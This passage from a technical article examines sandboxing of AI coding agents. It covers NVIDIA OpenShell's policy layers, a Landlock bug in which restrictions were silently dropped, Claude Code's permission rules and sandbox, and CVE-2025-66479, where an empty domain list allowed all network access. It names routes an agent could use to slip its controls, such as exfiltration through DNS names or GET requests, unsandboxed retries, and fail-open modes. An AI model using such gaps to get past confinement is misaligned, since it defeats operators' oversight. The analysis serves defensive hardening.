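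During that discussion Sarai came to think that the plan for extending the specification had been "a bit misguided". The rule about unknown fields was meant to let companies add their own extensions. Sarai suspected that it was also partly due to Go's standard JSON parser, which could not reject unknown fields when work on the specification began. Every `config.json` states which version of the OCI specification it follows, and the specification describes a version 1.1 configuration as incompatible with a runtime that supports only 1.0. But runtimes don't reject configurations written for versions they don't support.

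Rejecting all unknown fields would be safer, and rata had written a patch for runc that did so. He never submitted it because it would have violated the specification. Rejecting them all would also prevent containers from running if their configurations contain harmless extensions, such as a note for a monitoring tool. The format does not let an old runtime distinguish fields it can safely ignore from fields that restrict the container.

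#### Proposed remedies

For Landlock, rata wanted runtimes to report their support through `features`, a command that prints what a low-level runtime can do. containerd could run it first and refuse to create the container if Landlock was not on the list. Old runtimes would fail this check without any code changes because they have no Landlock entry to print. The developers had already adopted this approach for translated file owners, and *features* implements it in a runtime. The approach depends on the high-level runtime to check the list and refuse the container if support is missing, so the risk moves from the low-level runtime to the high-level one.

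The reviewers also disagreed about how to write the rules. The draft gave each Landlock access right a name, and a runtime would need an update to recognize each new name before it could use the right. New Linux kernels come out several times a year, often with changes to Landlock, and the December 2024 draft already lacked a right for controlling devices. rata suggested using the kernel's own numbers, so that administrators could use new rights without waiting for a new OCI specification. l0kod preferred names with well-defined meanings, because most users think in terms of groups such as "read-only", but would accept both.

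Others questioned whether the feature was worth having, including one maintainer, utam0k, who worried that nobody would use it and that it would only add maintenance work. utam0k had also asked what should happen when someone starts another process in a running container, as `docker exec` does. A process passes its Landlock restrictions to its children, but this new process comes from outside the container, so the runtime would have to apply the rules to it separately.

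In February 2025 l0kod published an experimental library and a JSON format for Landlock rules that the OCI specification and other programs could share. The format rejected unknown fields. rata replied that the OCI specification could not adopt that rule, and l0kod agreed to make it optional for OCI but keep it elsewhere. The library is written in Rust and runc in Go, so another maintainer, Akihiro Suda, accepted the library only as an optional component. As of 23 September 2025 the proposal was still open, and l0kod planned for Linux distributions to ship the library separately, as they do with libseccomp.

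## OpenShell: one agent policy enforced by four mechanisms

OpenShell is an open-source system from NVIDIA that runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in containers. Its own supervisor program applies Landlock just before the agent starts, so OpenShell does not need low-level runtimes such as runc to support Landlock. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, dates the first working releases to 16 and 17 March 2026. In April NVIDIA still called OpenShell alpha software for a single developer, and by November the software had reached version 0.1.

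An operator describes what the agent may do in one policy file, written in YAML, a text format for configuration. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* divides the protection into four layers:

| Layer | Mechanism | Source of the rules | Can an operator change them while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Landlock | Policy file | No |
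| Processes | Switch to an unprivileged user, and seccomp | Policy file for the user, a fixed list for seccomp | No |
| Network | Proxy that queries OPA | Policy file | Yes |
| Model calls | Proxy for the address `inference.local` | A separate command | Yes |

An operator can approve a new network destination while the agent is running, and OpenShell keeps it in that sandbox's policy until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. Two sandboxes that started from the same policy file can therefore end up enforcing different rules.

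The network layer avoids two problems described in the first section. OPA evaluates only the requests a caller submits, but here the caller is a proxy. The sandbox has its own network namespace, and processes inside it can reach only that proxy. The proxy also checks the host, the port and the calling program together, so a rule can permit the registry on port 443 without permitting it on port 22. If someone replaces the program's file during a session, the new file's hash doesn't match the one the proxy recorded at first use, and the proxy denies the connection.

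The fixed seccomp filter blocks io_uring, whose requests would bypass the filter. It also blocks the system call that installs further seccomp filters. NVIDIA does this to prevent evasion, but it also stops a program inside the sandbox from using that call to restrict itself more tightly.

### The example specification as an OpenShell policy

The specification in the first section let an agent read /project, write only under /project/out, and contact one package registry. If the registry is npm, which hosts JavaScript packages, the OpenShell policy might be:

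```
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /project]
  read_write: [/tmp, /project/out]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
network_policies:
  registry:
    endpoints:
      - host: registry.npmjs.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/npm
      - path: /usr/bin/node
```

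The system directories and /tmp are additions, because programs need their libraries and often a place for temporary files.

Landlock combines the permissions from every rule that covers a path, so /project/out is writable although it lies inside a read-only directory. But if the operator made /project writable and listed one configuration file inside it as read-only, the agent could still write to that file, because the rule for the directory already grants that access. To protect the file, the operator would have to list the writable subdirectories one by one or mount the file read-only. In the network section, a deny rule does override any broader permission, so an operator who has seen exceptions work there could easily expect them to work in the file section too.

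Name lookups made by ping let secrets out of Claude Code. This is less of a problem in OpenShell because the proxy looks up the registry's address itself, and only after OPA has allowed the connection. But NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* now also describes a `tcp` setting that lets programs that can't use a proxy look up the names of permitted hosts. It warns that a wildcard in the host name permits lookups of every matching name, and an agent could put data in those names. An exact host name avoids this.

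The schema marks `landlock`, `protocol` and `enforcement` as optional. An operator who omits them gets weaker protection, for a different reason in each case.

### What "read-only" permits

The file section has a list called `read_only`, and the network section has a preset called `read-only`. OpenShell translates the preset separately for each web protocol. In a REST interface, each request has a method such as GET or POST. A WebSocket is a two-way connection that begins with an HTTP request called the handshake. In GraphQL, the request body specifies an operation, which can be a query, a mutation (a change) or a subscription to updates.

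| Where the setting applies | "Read-only" permits | "Read-write" permits |
|---|---|---|
| Files, under Landlock | Reading | Full access |
| REST | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | The same, plus POST, PUT and PATCH |
| WebSocket | The handshake | The handshake and text messages from the client |
| GraphQL | Queries | Queries and mutations |
| MCP and JSON-RPC | Nothing, because OpenShell rejects the setting | Nothing, because OpenShell rejects the setting |

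Each of these choices is reasonable on its own, but together they give "read-write" different meanings, most clearly for deletion. An agent with read-write access to a directory can delete the files in it. Read-write access to a REST interface excludes the DELETE method. Read-write access to a GraphQL interface includes all mutations, some of which delete things. GitHub offers both kinds of interface, and one of NVIDIA's sample policies adds a rule to its GraphQL endpoint to deny the mutation `deleteRepository`. Without that rule, an operator who chose "read-write" for both interfaces would block the DELETE method on the REST interface but permit deletion through GraphQL.

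The preset can also block requests that only read. Git, the version-control program, downloads code with a POST request to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`, and the REST preset refuses that request. NVIDIA's schema shows how to allow it with an explicit rule for that method and path. "Read-only" also excludes GraphQL subscriptions, which only deliver updates.

"Read-only" doesn't stop an agent from sending information. A GET request can carry data in its address, and NVIDIA warns that every permitted endpoint is a possible way for data to leave. HTTP's conventions require that GET requests change nothing important on the server, but the proxy can't check whether a particular server follows them. On a WebSocket, the message rules cover only text. The proxy relays binary messages without inspecting them, except on endpoints for which OpenShell manages credentials. There, it rejects them by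 default.

Landlock also doesn't enforce the full ordinary meaning of "read-only" because, as the first section explained, it can't restrict changes to permission bits. It doesn't restrict stat, the call that returns a file's size, owner and dates, so an agent may learn these details about a file the policy makes "inaccessible".

Choosing the wrong protocol can make a rule too strict or too permissive. GraphQL queries and mutations usually both arrive as POST requests to the same path, so a proxy that checks only methods and paths can't distinguish them. If an operator labels a GraphQL endpoint `rest`, "read-only" blocks the queries and "read-write" lets all the mutations through. The `graphql` setting fixes this by making the proxy read the operation in the request body.

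MCP, the Model Context Protocol, raises the same difficulty. Agents use it to call outside tools, and it is built on JSON-RPC, a format for calling functions on another machine. In May 2026 NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* covered only REST, WebSocket and GraphQL. When NVIDIA added MCP and JSON-RPC, it made OpenShell reject the "read-only" preset for them instead of reusing its REST meaning, because HTTP methods and paths "cannot authorize JSON-RPC safely". Operators have to list the permitted methods or tools, or explicitly turn on a profile that permits all the usual ones. A rejected policy is inconvenient, but the operator notices it immediately.

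Even an explicit MCP rule can match only a tool's name, not its arguments. If one database tool can both look up records and delete them, the rule has to permit both or neither. The tool's developer could split it into two tools with separate names.

### Leaving out the protocol

If an endpoint has no `protocol` setting, the proxy checks the host, the port and the program, then relays the connection without inspecting it, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload, or one path on a server from another.

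In NVIDIA's introductory example, a read-only policy for GitHub's API allows a GET request but rejects a POST request that would create an issue, returning `policy_denied`. Without the protocol setting, the proxy wouldn't inspect the requests, and both would pass because they go from a permitted program to a permitted host. Both would also pass with the protocol set if `tls` were set to `skip`, because the proxy couldn't read the encrypted traffic.

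Passing traffic uninspected is a sensible default for databases and other services that don't use HTTP, but a poor one for web interfaces. NVIDIA lists omitting the protocol on a web endpoint first among its common mistakes. The current schema rejects deny rules on an endpoint without a protocol, but its list of checks doesn't include `access: read-only` on such an endpoint. The schema is stricter when OpenShell manages a credential for the endpoint. The operator must then either choose a protocol that the proxy can inspect or set `allow_uninspected_credentials`, whose name makes the risk clear to a reviewer.

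The schema also rejects an empty list of permitted requests, which would be as ambiguous as runc's empty seccomp section. OpenShell tells the operator to remove the list or ask for full access.

### Audit and enforce

Even with the right protocol and preset, a policy blocks no requests to a permitted host if its `enforcement` setting is `audit`. The proxy logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them. With the other value, `enforce`, it refuses them. NVIDIA's security guide, as of June 2026, gives `audit` as the default. The schema reference from September describes both values without naming a default.

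Audit mode applies only to requests inside a permitted connection. The proxy still denies connections to hosts that aren't in the policy. But if the operator leaves out the `enforcement` line for the npm registry, the agent can send the registry any request, including one that publishes a package.

The complete example policy at the end of NVIDIA's schema reference has this omission. It sets `access: read-only` for both the GitHub and npm endpoints, but `enforcement: enforce` only for GitHub. If the default is still `audit`, anyone who copies the example gets a read-only rule for npm that blocks nothing. Adding `enforcement: enforce` to the npm endpoint fixes this.

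Starting in audit mode lets an operator find rules that are too strict before they break the agent's work, because the log shows which legitimate requests they would have blocked. NVIDIA recommends switching to `enforce` once the log looks right, and lists enforcing rules without a trial as a common mistake. But the log of violations doesn't show which rules are too permissive, because a request that a rule wrongly allows isn't a violation. The agent is also unprotected during the trial, so an operator should probably use harmless data and credentials that can't change anything important.

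A separate tool checks the policy itself. Watson (2026) proposed a prover for OpenShell that checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write despite "read-only intent". It uses Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true. NVIDIA now presents a policy prover as one of OpenShell's four main parts. It examines the permissions a policy grants, so it would not have caught the problem in the next case, where the policy was correct but the sandbox didn't enforce it.

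### Issue 803: the right policy and a writable directory

Issue 803 in OpenShell's public bug tracker reported that Landlock had no effect in version 0.0.26, which NVIDIA released on 9 April 2026. The policy listed /sandbox as read-only, and the status command showed that policy correctly, yet a user could create a file there. The affected machines ran Linux 5.15 and 6.8, both new enough to support Landlock.

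Landlock identifies a directory by an open file descriptor, so the supervisor has to open every path in the policy before it can make a rule for it. Version 0.0.26 started the agent's process in this order:

1. The process gave up root and became the unprivileged user `sandbox`.
2. It tried to open each path in the policy and add a Landlock rule for it.
3. It asked the kernel to apply the rules to itself.
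4. It started the agent.

In step 2 the process no longer had root's rights, so it couldn't open directories that only root may enter. The policy used the default setting for Landlock, `best_effort`, which skips any path it can't open. If no path opened, the function treated this as an error, but best-effort mode caught the error and returned success. The supervisor then started the agent with no Landlock restrictions.

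Skipping paths has a peculiar effect. Each Landlock rule adds some permitted accesses, so if *K* is the set of paths that the process managed to open and *R(p)* is what the rule for path *p* grants, Landlock permits

⋃ *R(p)*, over all *p* in *K*.

Removing a path from *K* can only shrink this union. If *K* is empty, the union is too, and Landlock would deny every file access that the ruleset covers, so the agent couldn't load its own libraries. OpenShell therefore refuses to apply an empty ruleset, and in best-effort mode it continues without any ruleset.

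| Paths that the process can open | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| /usr, /project and /project/out | Read the project and write its report |
| /usr and /project | Read the project but write nothing |
| /usr | Run programs but read nothing in the project |
| None | Anything that ordinary file permissions allow |

Each failure makes the sandbox stricter, except the last, which removes the restriction altogether. Someone who tests a policy with one unreadable path would therefore conclude that failures are safe.

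Best-effort mode is supposed to warn the operator when it drops a restriction, but here the warning was lost too. The supervisor creates the agent's process by copying itself, and its logging system doesn't work in the copy. All the messages about Landlock came from the copy, so none reached the sandbox's log.

### The two-phase fix

The day after the release of 0.0.26, a fix by johntmyers appeared as pull request 810, *fix(sandbox): two-phase Landlock to fix privilege ordering and add enforcement tests*. It splits the work between two functions. The first, `prepare`, runs as root, opens the paths and builds the ruleset. The process then gives up root, and the second, `enforce`, applies the ruleset, a step that needs no special privileges.

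Applying Landlock before giving up root can fail, because the process has to read /etc/passwd and /etc/group to change users, and Landlock may already have blocked those files. Opening the paths early and applying the rules late avoids both problems. This doesn't give the agent root's access to the opened directories, because the ordinary file permissions still apply to the `sandbox` user, and both layers must allow each access.

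The repair covers all three ways of starting a process in the sandbox: the main program, an interactive remote session and a single remote command. It also makes the supervisor check for Landlock support before it copies itself, so that the result reaches the log.

johntmyers added five tests that attempt real file accesses in a sandbox:

- The agent can read a read-only path but can't write to it.
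- It can read and write a read-write path.
- It can't access a path outside the policy.
- It can't access a path outside the policy even if the `sandbox` user owns it.
- Landlock still applies when only root can open the paths in the policy.

A denial in the third test could come from Landlock or from ordinary permissions, but a denial in the fourth must come from Landlock, because the owner of a file can normally open it. Only the fifth test detects the fault. The first four already passed on the old code because their policies included paths that any user could open. johntmyers dropped another test, which used stat to check whether /root was on the list of permitted paths, after learning that Landlock doesn't restrict stat.

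#### A check of the wrong mechanism

Besides the writable directory, issue 803's other evidence was that the file /proc/1/attr/current contained the word "unconfined". The GitHub user mjamiv tested the repair on a live system by checking a similar file, found the same word before and after, and reported that Landlock still wasn't taking effect.

That file holds the process's label from AppArmor or SELinux. Landlock has no such file, and a process can be "unconfined" by AppArmor while still restricted by Landlock, so the check would have given the same result whether or not the repair worked. johntmyers pointed this out and recommended testing with a write to a path outside the policy.

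mjamiv repeated the comparison with the log messages instead. With the repair, OpenShell logged that it had built a ruleset with 14 rules and skipped two paths. The older version, 0.0.25, logged nothing about Landlock. mjamiv considered this unambiguous, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The older version couldn't log these messages even if Landlock was working, and a message that OpenShell has built a ruleset doesn't prove that the kernel applied it. The five tests and johntmyers's own attempts to write files are better evidence.

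Some doubt remains about what caused the failure originally reported in issue 803. The policy included /tmp, which any user can normally open, so at least one rule should have remained. The issue listed other possible causes, including a container runtime whose seccomp profile blocks Landlock's system calls. Opening the paths as root wouldn't fix that, although the supervisor's new check should at least log it.

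The repair came out between 13 April and June, but it isn't clear which version first contained it. The pull request was still open on 13 April, when NVIDIA released version 0.0.28. By June, NVIDIA's security guide described the two-phase setup as OpenShell's normal behaviour. NVIDIA released new versions almost every working day after 0.0.28, and PyPI lists their dates but not their changes.

### Best effort or strict enforcement

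The repair kept best-effort mode as the default. At first, the new `enforce` function stopped the sandbox from starting if the kernel refused the ruleset, but johntmyers changed it to log the failure and continue. The current schema gives operators two choices:

| Problem | `best_effort` | `hard_requirement` |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel doesn't support Landlock | Warns and continues without it | Refuses to start |
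| OpenShell can't open one path | Skips the path and applies the other rules | Refuses to start |
| OpenShell can't open any path | Warns and continues without Landlock | Refuses to start |

In the kernel's own documentation, Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, which gives users whatever protection is available, because developers can't know which kernel their users have. The sample code there checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports and removes the features it lacks. In OpenShell, an agent without Landlock still runs as an unprivileged user, behind the network proxy and the seccomp filter. If a sandbox won't start without Landlock, its user may run the agent with no sandbox at all, much as people responded to Docker's clone3 fault by turning off seccomp.

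That advice suits a program that restricts itself, such as a document viewer that might open a malicious file. Its users want to read the document, and any protection is a bonus. People use OpenShell because they don't trust the agent, so restricting it is a large part of what they want. OpenShell also applies best effort in cases that don't involve old kernels. The machines in issue 803 had kernels that supported Landlock, so an operator had no reason to expect less than full protection.

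Continuing after a failure is defensible only if the operator finds out, and in 0.0.26 nobody did. *fix(security): warn when Landlock may silently degrade* (fdzdev, 2026) added a warning to NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for setting up agents in OpenShell, for users whose kernel is older than 5.13, the first version with Landlock. The change was merged on 11 April, while pull request 810 was still open. It wouldn't have helped on the machines in issue 803, which would have passed the check because it tests for an old kernel, one cause of missing protection, and not for the protection itself. OpenShell now reports a high-severity finding when it drops a restriction, which is an improvement if someone reads the reports.

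Other parts of OpenShell have different defaults. If an operator adds a filter that removes secrets from outgoing requests and the filter fails, OpenShell denies the request unless the policy tells it to continue. Someone who knows only this default could reasonably assume that Landlock also fails closed.

Strict mode refuses to start even if the only problem is a path that doesn't exist. NVIDIA gives the example of /app, which is on OpenShell's standard list but missing from many container images. Skipping one path never gives the agent more access than the policy allows. A third mode could skip missing paths but refuse to start without any Landlock rules, which would avoid the failure in issue 803 and most of the inconvenience, but NVIDIA documents no such mode. It recommends `best_effort` for development and `hard_requirement` where any gap is unacceptable. For an agent that handles untrusted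 text, `hard_requirement` is the safer choice, provided the operator first removes missing paths from the policy.

Strict mode guarantees only that the kernel has accepted the rules OpenShell submitted. In mjamiv's log from April, the kernel supported version 4 of Landlock's interface, but OpenShell built its ruleset for version 2. Landlock added a separate right to truncate files in version 3, so a version 2 ruleset can't stop an agent from emptying a file that the policy makes read-only if ordinary permissions let the agent write to it. `hard_requirement` would not report a problem. NVIDIA's guide from June states that OpenShell uses the highest version available, which would close this gap on any kernel that supports version 3 or later.

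## Claude Code: tool permission rules and the operating-system sandbox

OpenShell puts the whole agent inside its sandbox, while Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands the agent runs. The agent's own process and its tools for reading and editing files stay outside the sandbox. A second layer, the permission rules, covers those tools. Claude Code checks the rules before it carries out a tool call, which is the model's structured request to use a tool. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, instructions in a prompt can change what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code permits.

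The sandbox applies to a shell command and every process the command starts. It relies on the operating system, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. As Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments explains, the file tools, hooks (commands a user registers to run at certain points) and MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine.

### One secrets file, two layers

Suppose a project keeps its passwords in a file called .env, and a developer wants the agent never to read it. The settings might be:

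```
{
  "permissions": { "deny": ["Read(./.env)"] },
  "sandbox": { "enabled": true, "failIfUnavailable": true }
}
```

Claude Code checks the rule before tool calls and, according to Anthropic's settings reference, also adds the rule's path to `denyRead`, the sandbox's list of paths that shell commands may not read.

| Action | With the permission rule alone | With the sandbox as well |
|---|---|---|
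| The Read tool opens the file | Blocked | Blocked, by the rule |
| The Edit or Write tool changes the file | Blocked | Blocked, by the rule |
| The Grep tool searches the project | Claude Code tries to leave the file out | The same |
| A familiar shell command, such as `cat`, names the file | Blocked | Blocked, by both |
| A script or build tool opens the file itself | Not blocked | Blocked, by the sandbox |
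| An MCP server or a hook opens the file | Not blocked | Not blocked |

The fifth row shows the main reason to turn on the sandbox. A command that starts a script doesn't have to mention .env, so Claude Code can't tell from the command that the script will read it. With the sandbox on, the operating system can block the script when it tries to open the file. For the last row, the developer could deny a particular MCP tool by name, or run all of Claude Code inside a container.

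Claude Code copies read restrictions from permission rules to the sandbox, but not from the sandbox to permission rules. If a developer lists a path in the sandbox's `denyRead` setting and writes no permission rule, the Read tool can still open the file. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, calls it "the most common mistake" to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. A permission rule is the better choice because it applies to both the Read tool and the sandbox.

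The same path can mean different things in `denyRead` and in a permission rule, which matters to anyone who writes both lists by hand. In `denyRead`, `/secrets` is a directory at the root of the file system. In a permission rule, a path with a single leading slash is relative to a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule. `Read(/secrets/**)` protects the project's own secrets directory if it is in the project's settings, but `~/.claude/secrets` if it is in a user's personal settings. Two leading slashes mean an absolute path in both layers.

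On Linux, most wildcards in Edit rules also don't work for sandboxed commands, so a rule can stop the Edit tool from changing a file without stopping a shell command from changing it. The sandbox's settings panel shows a warning about these rules, and the developer can fix them by listing the paths in full.

The layers also treat exceptions differently. An allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule, but the sandbox's `allowRead` list reopens paths inside a blocked region. If a company denies a directory with a permission rule and a developer adds one of its subdirectories to `allowRead`, the Read tool would still refuse to read the subdirectory, but shell commands could presumably read it. Administrators can prevent this with a setting that accepts `allowRead` entries only from the company's configuration.

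### When commands run outside the sandbox

The sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it. This is fail-open behaviour, like OpenShell's best-effort mode. The `failIfUnavailable` line in the example makes Claude Code exit instead.

Even when the sandbox works, the model may send a request to rerun a blocked command outside it. The permission mode and allow rules determine whether a person must approve the retry. In the example, a script that failed to read .env inside the sandbox could then succeed. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. Users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes this list as a convenience, not a security boundary.

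The sandbox can also change what a permission rule does. A user who wants to approve every shell command can write an ask rule for the whole Bash tool. But Claude Code has an option to run sandboxed commands without a prompt, and when that option is on, Claude Code usually skips the ask rule for those commands. Anthropic reasons that the sandbox replaces the prompt. This makes sense if the user wanted the prompt for safety, but less sense if they wanted to follow what the agent was doing. The option was on by default until version 2.1.324. The settings reference now lists it as off by default, although the permissions guide still describes it as on.

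### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code tests each tool call against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. If no rule matches, the decision depends on the permission mode. Let *D*, *K* and *L* be the sets of calls that match a deny, an ask and an allow rule. The rules let a call run without a prompt if it is in

*L* \ (*D* ∪ *K*).

A more specific rule gets no priority over a broader one. If a developer denies `Bash(aws *)` and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, Claude Code blocks `aws s3 ls`. This will surprise people used to narrower rules taking priority, but they will find out as soon as the command fails. Ignoring specificity also makes the rules easy to combine, because adding an ordinary deny rule can only reduce the permitted calls, whichever settings file contains it. A project therefore can't undo a user's restriction. Mods, which are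 add-ons that a user installs, are an exception. On a machine with no company-managed settings and no company login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block.

Several details of matching make allow rules narrower than deny rules:

- If a shell command consists of several commands joined together, every part needs permission, but one denied part blocks the whole command.
- If a path goes through a symbolic link, an allow rule must match both the link and its target. A deny rule needs to match only one of them.
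- An allow rule for `src/**` covers only the src directory at the top of the current directory. A deny rule with the same pattern covers directories named src at any depth.

The first of these is the distinction between "every" and "some" that caused problems in Rego, and Claude Code applies the right one automatically. The drawback is that the same pattern can match different files in an allow rule than in a deny rule, so a developer can't reverse a rule just by moving it to the other list.

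### Text and effects

A shell rule matches the text of the command the model writes. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` matches commands that begin with "npm test". Before matching, Claude Code separates joined commands and removes a few common prefixes, such as one that sets a time limit. Differently written commands can run the same program, so Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

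Conversely, identical commands can have different effects. `npm test` runs whatever the project currently defines as its tests, which may be harmless today and read `.env` tomorrow. The permission layer receives the same text both times, so no rule on that text can allow one run and block the other. The sandbox can, because it checks which files the tests open.

Text rules are still useful. Suppose the user wants to approve each `git push`, which publishes code, but not each `git fetch`, which downloads it. Both commands may contact the same server over an encrypted connection, so a sandbox that permits or blocks whole domains can't distinguish them. An ask rule that matches the command's text can tell them apart, at least when the model writes the command in the usual way. Such a rule works well against an agent's ordinary mistakes, but the user needs the sandbox if the agent is following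 hostile instructions from a web page.

Anthropic also advises against shell rules meant to limit a download program to certain addresses, calling them fragile. A better method is to deny the shell's download programs, give the agent the WebFetch tool with a list of permitted domains, and limit the sandbox's network access. `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` matches the host name in the request. A wildcard at the end of a domain can't match past a dot, so `example.*` covers example.org but not example.evil.com. This avoids the fault in Gatekeeper's registry template, where anyone could register a name that began with a permitted one.

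Domain rules also affect the sandbox. The allow rules `WebFetch` and `WebFetch(domain:*)` both let the tool fetch any address. But Claude Code also adds the domain in the second rule to the sandbox's network list, and `*` matches every host. A developer who only wants to stop the prompts for web pages can use `WebFetch`, which leaves the shell's network access unchanged.

### Missing parameters and rules that never match

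Deny and ask rules can also match a parameter of a tool call. For example, the Agent tool starts a subagent (a second agent that works on part of the task), and the rule `Agent(model:opus)` matches calls that request Anthropic's Opus model. If a call omits the parameter, no rule on that parameter matches, not even `Agent(model:*)`.

Suppose a company denies `Agent(model:opus)` because it doesn't want subagents to use Opus. The rule doesn't match a call that names no model, so the subagent runs on the default, which could be Opus. The deny rules in Rego failed in the same way when a field was missing. The remedy is again to restrict the effect. The managed setting `deniedModels` blocks a model however someone refers to it, even when Claude Code chooses the default.

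Anthropic doesn't offer parameter rules for allowing calls, because one acceptable value wouldn't show that the rest of the call was safe. If it did offer them, a call that omitted the parameter would at least have led to a prompt.

Other rules have no effect from the moment Claude Code loads them:

| Deny rule in a settings file | What Claude Code does | How the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the parameter form for the text of a shell command | Ignores the rule | A warning at startup |
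| Names an MCP tool and adds a condition in parentheses | Skips the rule | A dialog at the start of an interactive session, and the output of `claude doctor` |
| Names a tool that doesn't exist | Keeps a rule that matches nothing | A warning at startup, unless the name contains an underscore or an asterisk |

These warnings improve on Gatekeeper, which did not warn that a rule with a wrong field name could never find a violation, but they have gaps. MCP tool names all begin with `mcp__`, so a misspelled one always contains an underscore and never triggers the third warning. The dialog in the second row appears only in interactive sessions, so before an unattended run someone would have to think to run `claude doctor` to learn of the problem.

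A developer can also write a reasonable rule for the wrong tool. Claude Code accepts `Grep(docs/**)` as a deny rule but doesn't apply it to searches, because it checks searches against Read rules. The developer has to write `Read(docs/**)`.

Claude Code interprets malformed rules restrictively where it can. If the path in a rule isn't a valid pattern, a deny rule still protects that exact path, while an allow rule approves nothing. If Claude Code can't read the permissions section of a company's managed settings, its file tools refuse to write outside the working directories.

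### CVE-2025-66479

Anthropic publishes the code behind the sandbox as a separate package, sandbox-runtime, which can also confine other programs. Its network settings include a list called `allowedDomains`. The package's documentation described an empty list as "no network access," but before version 0.0.16, an empty list let sandboxed programs connect to any server.

The researcher Aonan Guan found the fault by reading the code and then confirmed it in Claude Code. Guan (2025), in *allowedDomains*, reproduces the lines responsible, which worked as follows:

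1. The code looked for a list of domains in the settings. If there was none, it used an empty list.
2. It set `needsNetworkProxy` to true if the list contained at least one domain.
3. It passed this value to the platform's sandbox code as the answer to a different question, whether to restrict the network at all.

Step 2 is correct, because the proxy exists to let through connections to permitted domains, and an empty list permits none. The mistake is in step 3. A sandbox needs no proxy if the user has set no limits on the network or has forbidden all connections, and the code treated the second case as the first.

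Changing the test in step 2 wouldn't have been enough, because step 1 had already replaced a missing list with an empty one, so the two cases were identical by the time the code tested them. Blocking the network for every empty list would also have cut off users who had never asked for a restriction. This is the problem of clashing observations from the first section, except that here the kernel could have enforced either rule, but the translator had discarded the information needed to choose between them.

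The fix added a second variable, `needsNetworkRestriction`, which is true whenever the settings contain any network configuration. According to the security company Miggo, the runtime on Linux now puts the program in a new network namespace with no outside connection, and adds a proxy only if there are domains to permit.

| Network settings | Before version 0.0.16 | From version 0.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
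| None | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| An empty list of domains | Unrestricted | Empty namespace and no proxy, so no network |
| A list with example.com | Only example.com, through the proxy | Only example.com, through the proxy |

A test with one permitted domain would have missed the fault, which appeared only under the strictest policy, which permitted no domains. That policy is also the easiest to check, since any successful connection proves that it has failed. Guan checked it with a simple connection tool, which could connect in Claude Code 2.0.54 but not in 2.0.55.

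#### Disclosure and severity

According to Guan, the GitHub user bendrucker raised the problem on 18 November 2025, and Guan reported it independently three days later. Anthropic released the corrected package on 24 November and Claude Code 2.0.55 on 26 November. The official advisory followed on 4 December. CIRCL's *GHSA-9GQJ-5W7C-VX47* (2025), a copy of the advisory kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, credits bendrucker.

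The advisory covers only the sandbox-runtime package. Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, and Anthropic replied that the root cause was in sandbox-runtime. Claude Code's release notes mentioned a fix to "proxy DNS resolution" but no security problem. Guan's complaint about this seems fair, because someone who had set an empty list in Claude Code might never have heard of sandbox-runtime and needed to know that the agent had been able to send data anywhere.

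The official severity scores are very low. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 1.8 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives 2.3 under an older version of the scoring system. Both scores are based on a local attacker who already has high privileges. This poorly describes the danger to a coding agent, which may read hostile instructions on a web page and run code on the user's machine as a result. The fault affected only people who had chosen an empty list, probably a small group, but they were the users who had asked for the most protection.

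The current runtime is stricter about missing settings. According to Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments, a user who starts it as a separate program without a settings file gets no network access and very limited write access. If the file exists but is empty or invalid, the runtime does not start. A misplaced file therefore results in a stricter sandbox than the user intended, and Anthropic warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their settings loaded.

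### Two readings of an empty list

The faulty code treated an empty list as permitting everything, which other products do on purpose. A list with entries permits only those entries, whether it is meant as a complete statement of what is permitted or as an optional filter. An empty list permits nothing in the first case and everything in the second.

Under the second reading, each domain removed makes the policy stricter, until removing the last one lifts the restriction. OpenShell's handling of paths it couldn't open has the same awkward consequence.

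Products differ in which reading they use, even for settings with almost the same name. Cline is another coding agent, and Blaxel hosts sandboxes for agents.

| Setting | If left out | If empty |
|---|---|---|
| `allowedMcpServers` in Claude Code | Any MCP server | No MCP servers |
| `allowedChannelPlugins` in Claude Code | Anthropic's default list | No channel plugins |
| `allowedMCPServers` in Cline | Any local MCP server | Any local MCP server |
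| `allowedDomains` in Blaxel | Any domain not on the list of forbidden ones | Any domain not on the list of forbidden ones |

In June 2026 Anthropic's settings reference gave this rule for `allowedMcpServers`: "Undefined = no restrictions, empty array = lockdown." Cline documents just as clearly that an omitted or empty list applies no restriction, and Blaxel does the same for domains. Neither has the kind of fault in CVE-2025-66479, because the behaviour matches the documentation. But a company that moved from Claude Code to Cline and copied its empty list would go from allowing no MCP servers to allowing all local ones. To block local servers in Cline, it would have to use a separate setting, `mcpMarketplaceEnabled`.

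The first reading is safer for a security control. It could lock everyone out if an administrator leaves a field blank and the settings form saves an empty list, which is the argument for the second reading. But people notice and correct a lockout within hours, whereas nobody may notice that a restriction has vanished. It is safer still to reject empty lists and make the author choose between "none" and "all" in words, as OpenShell does for permitted requests.

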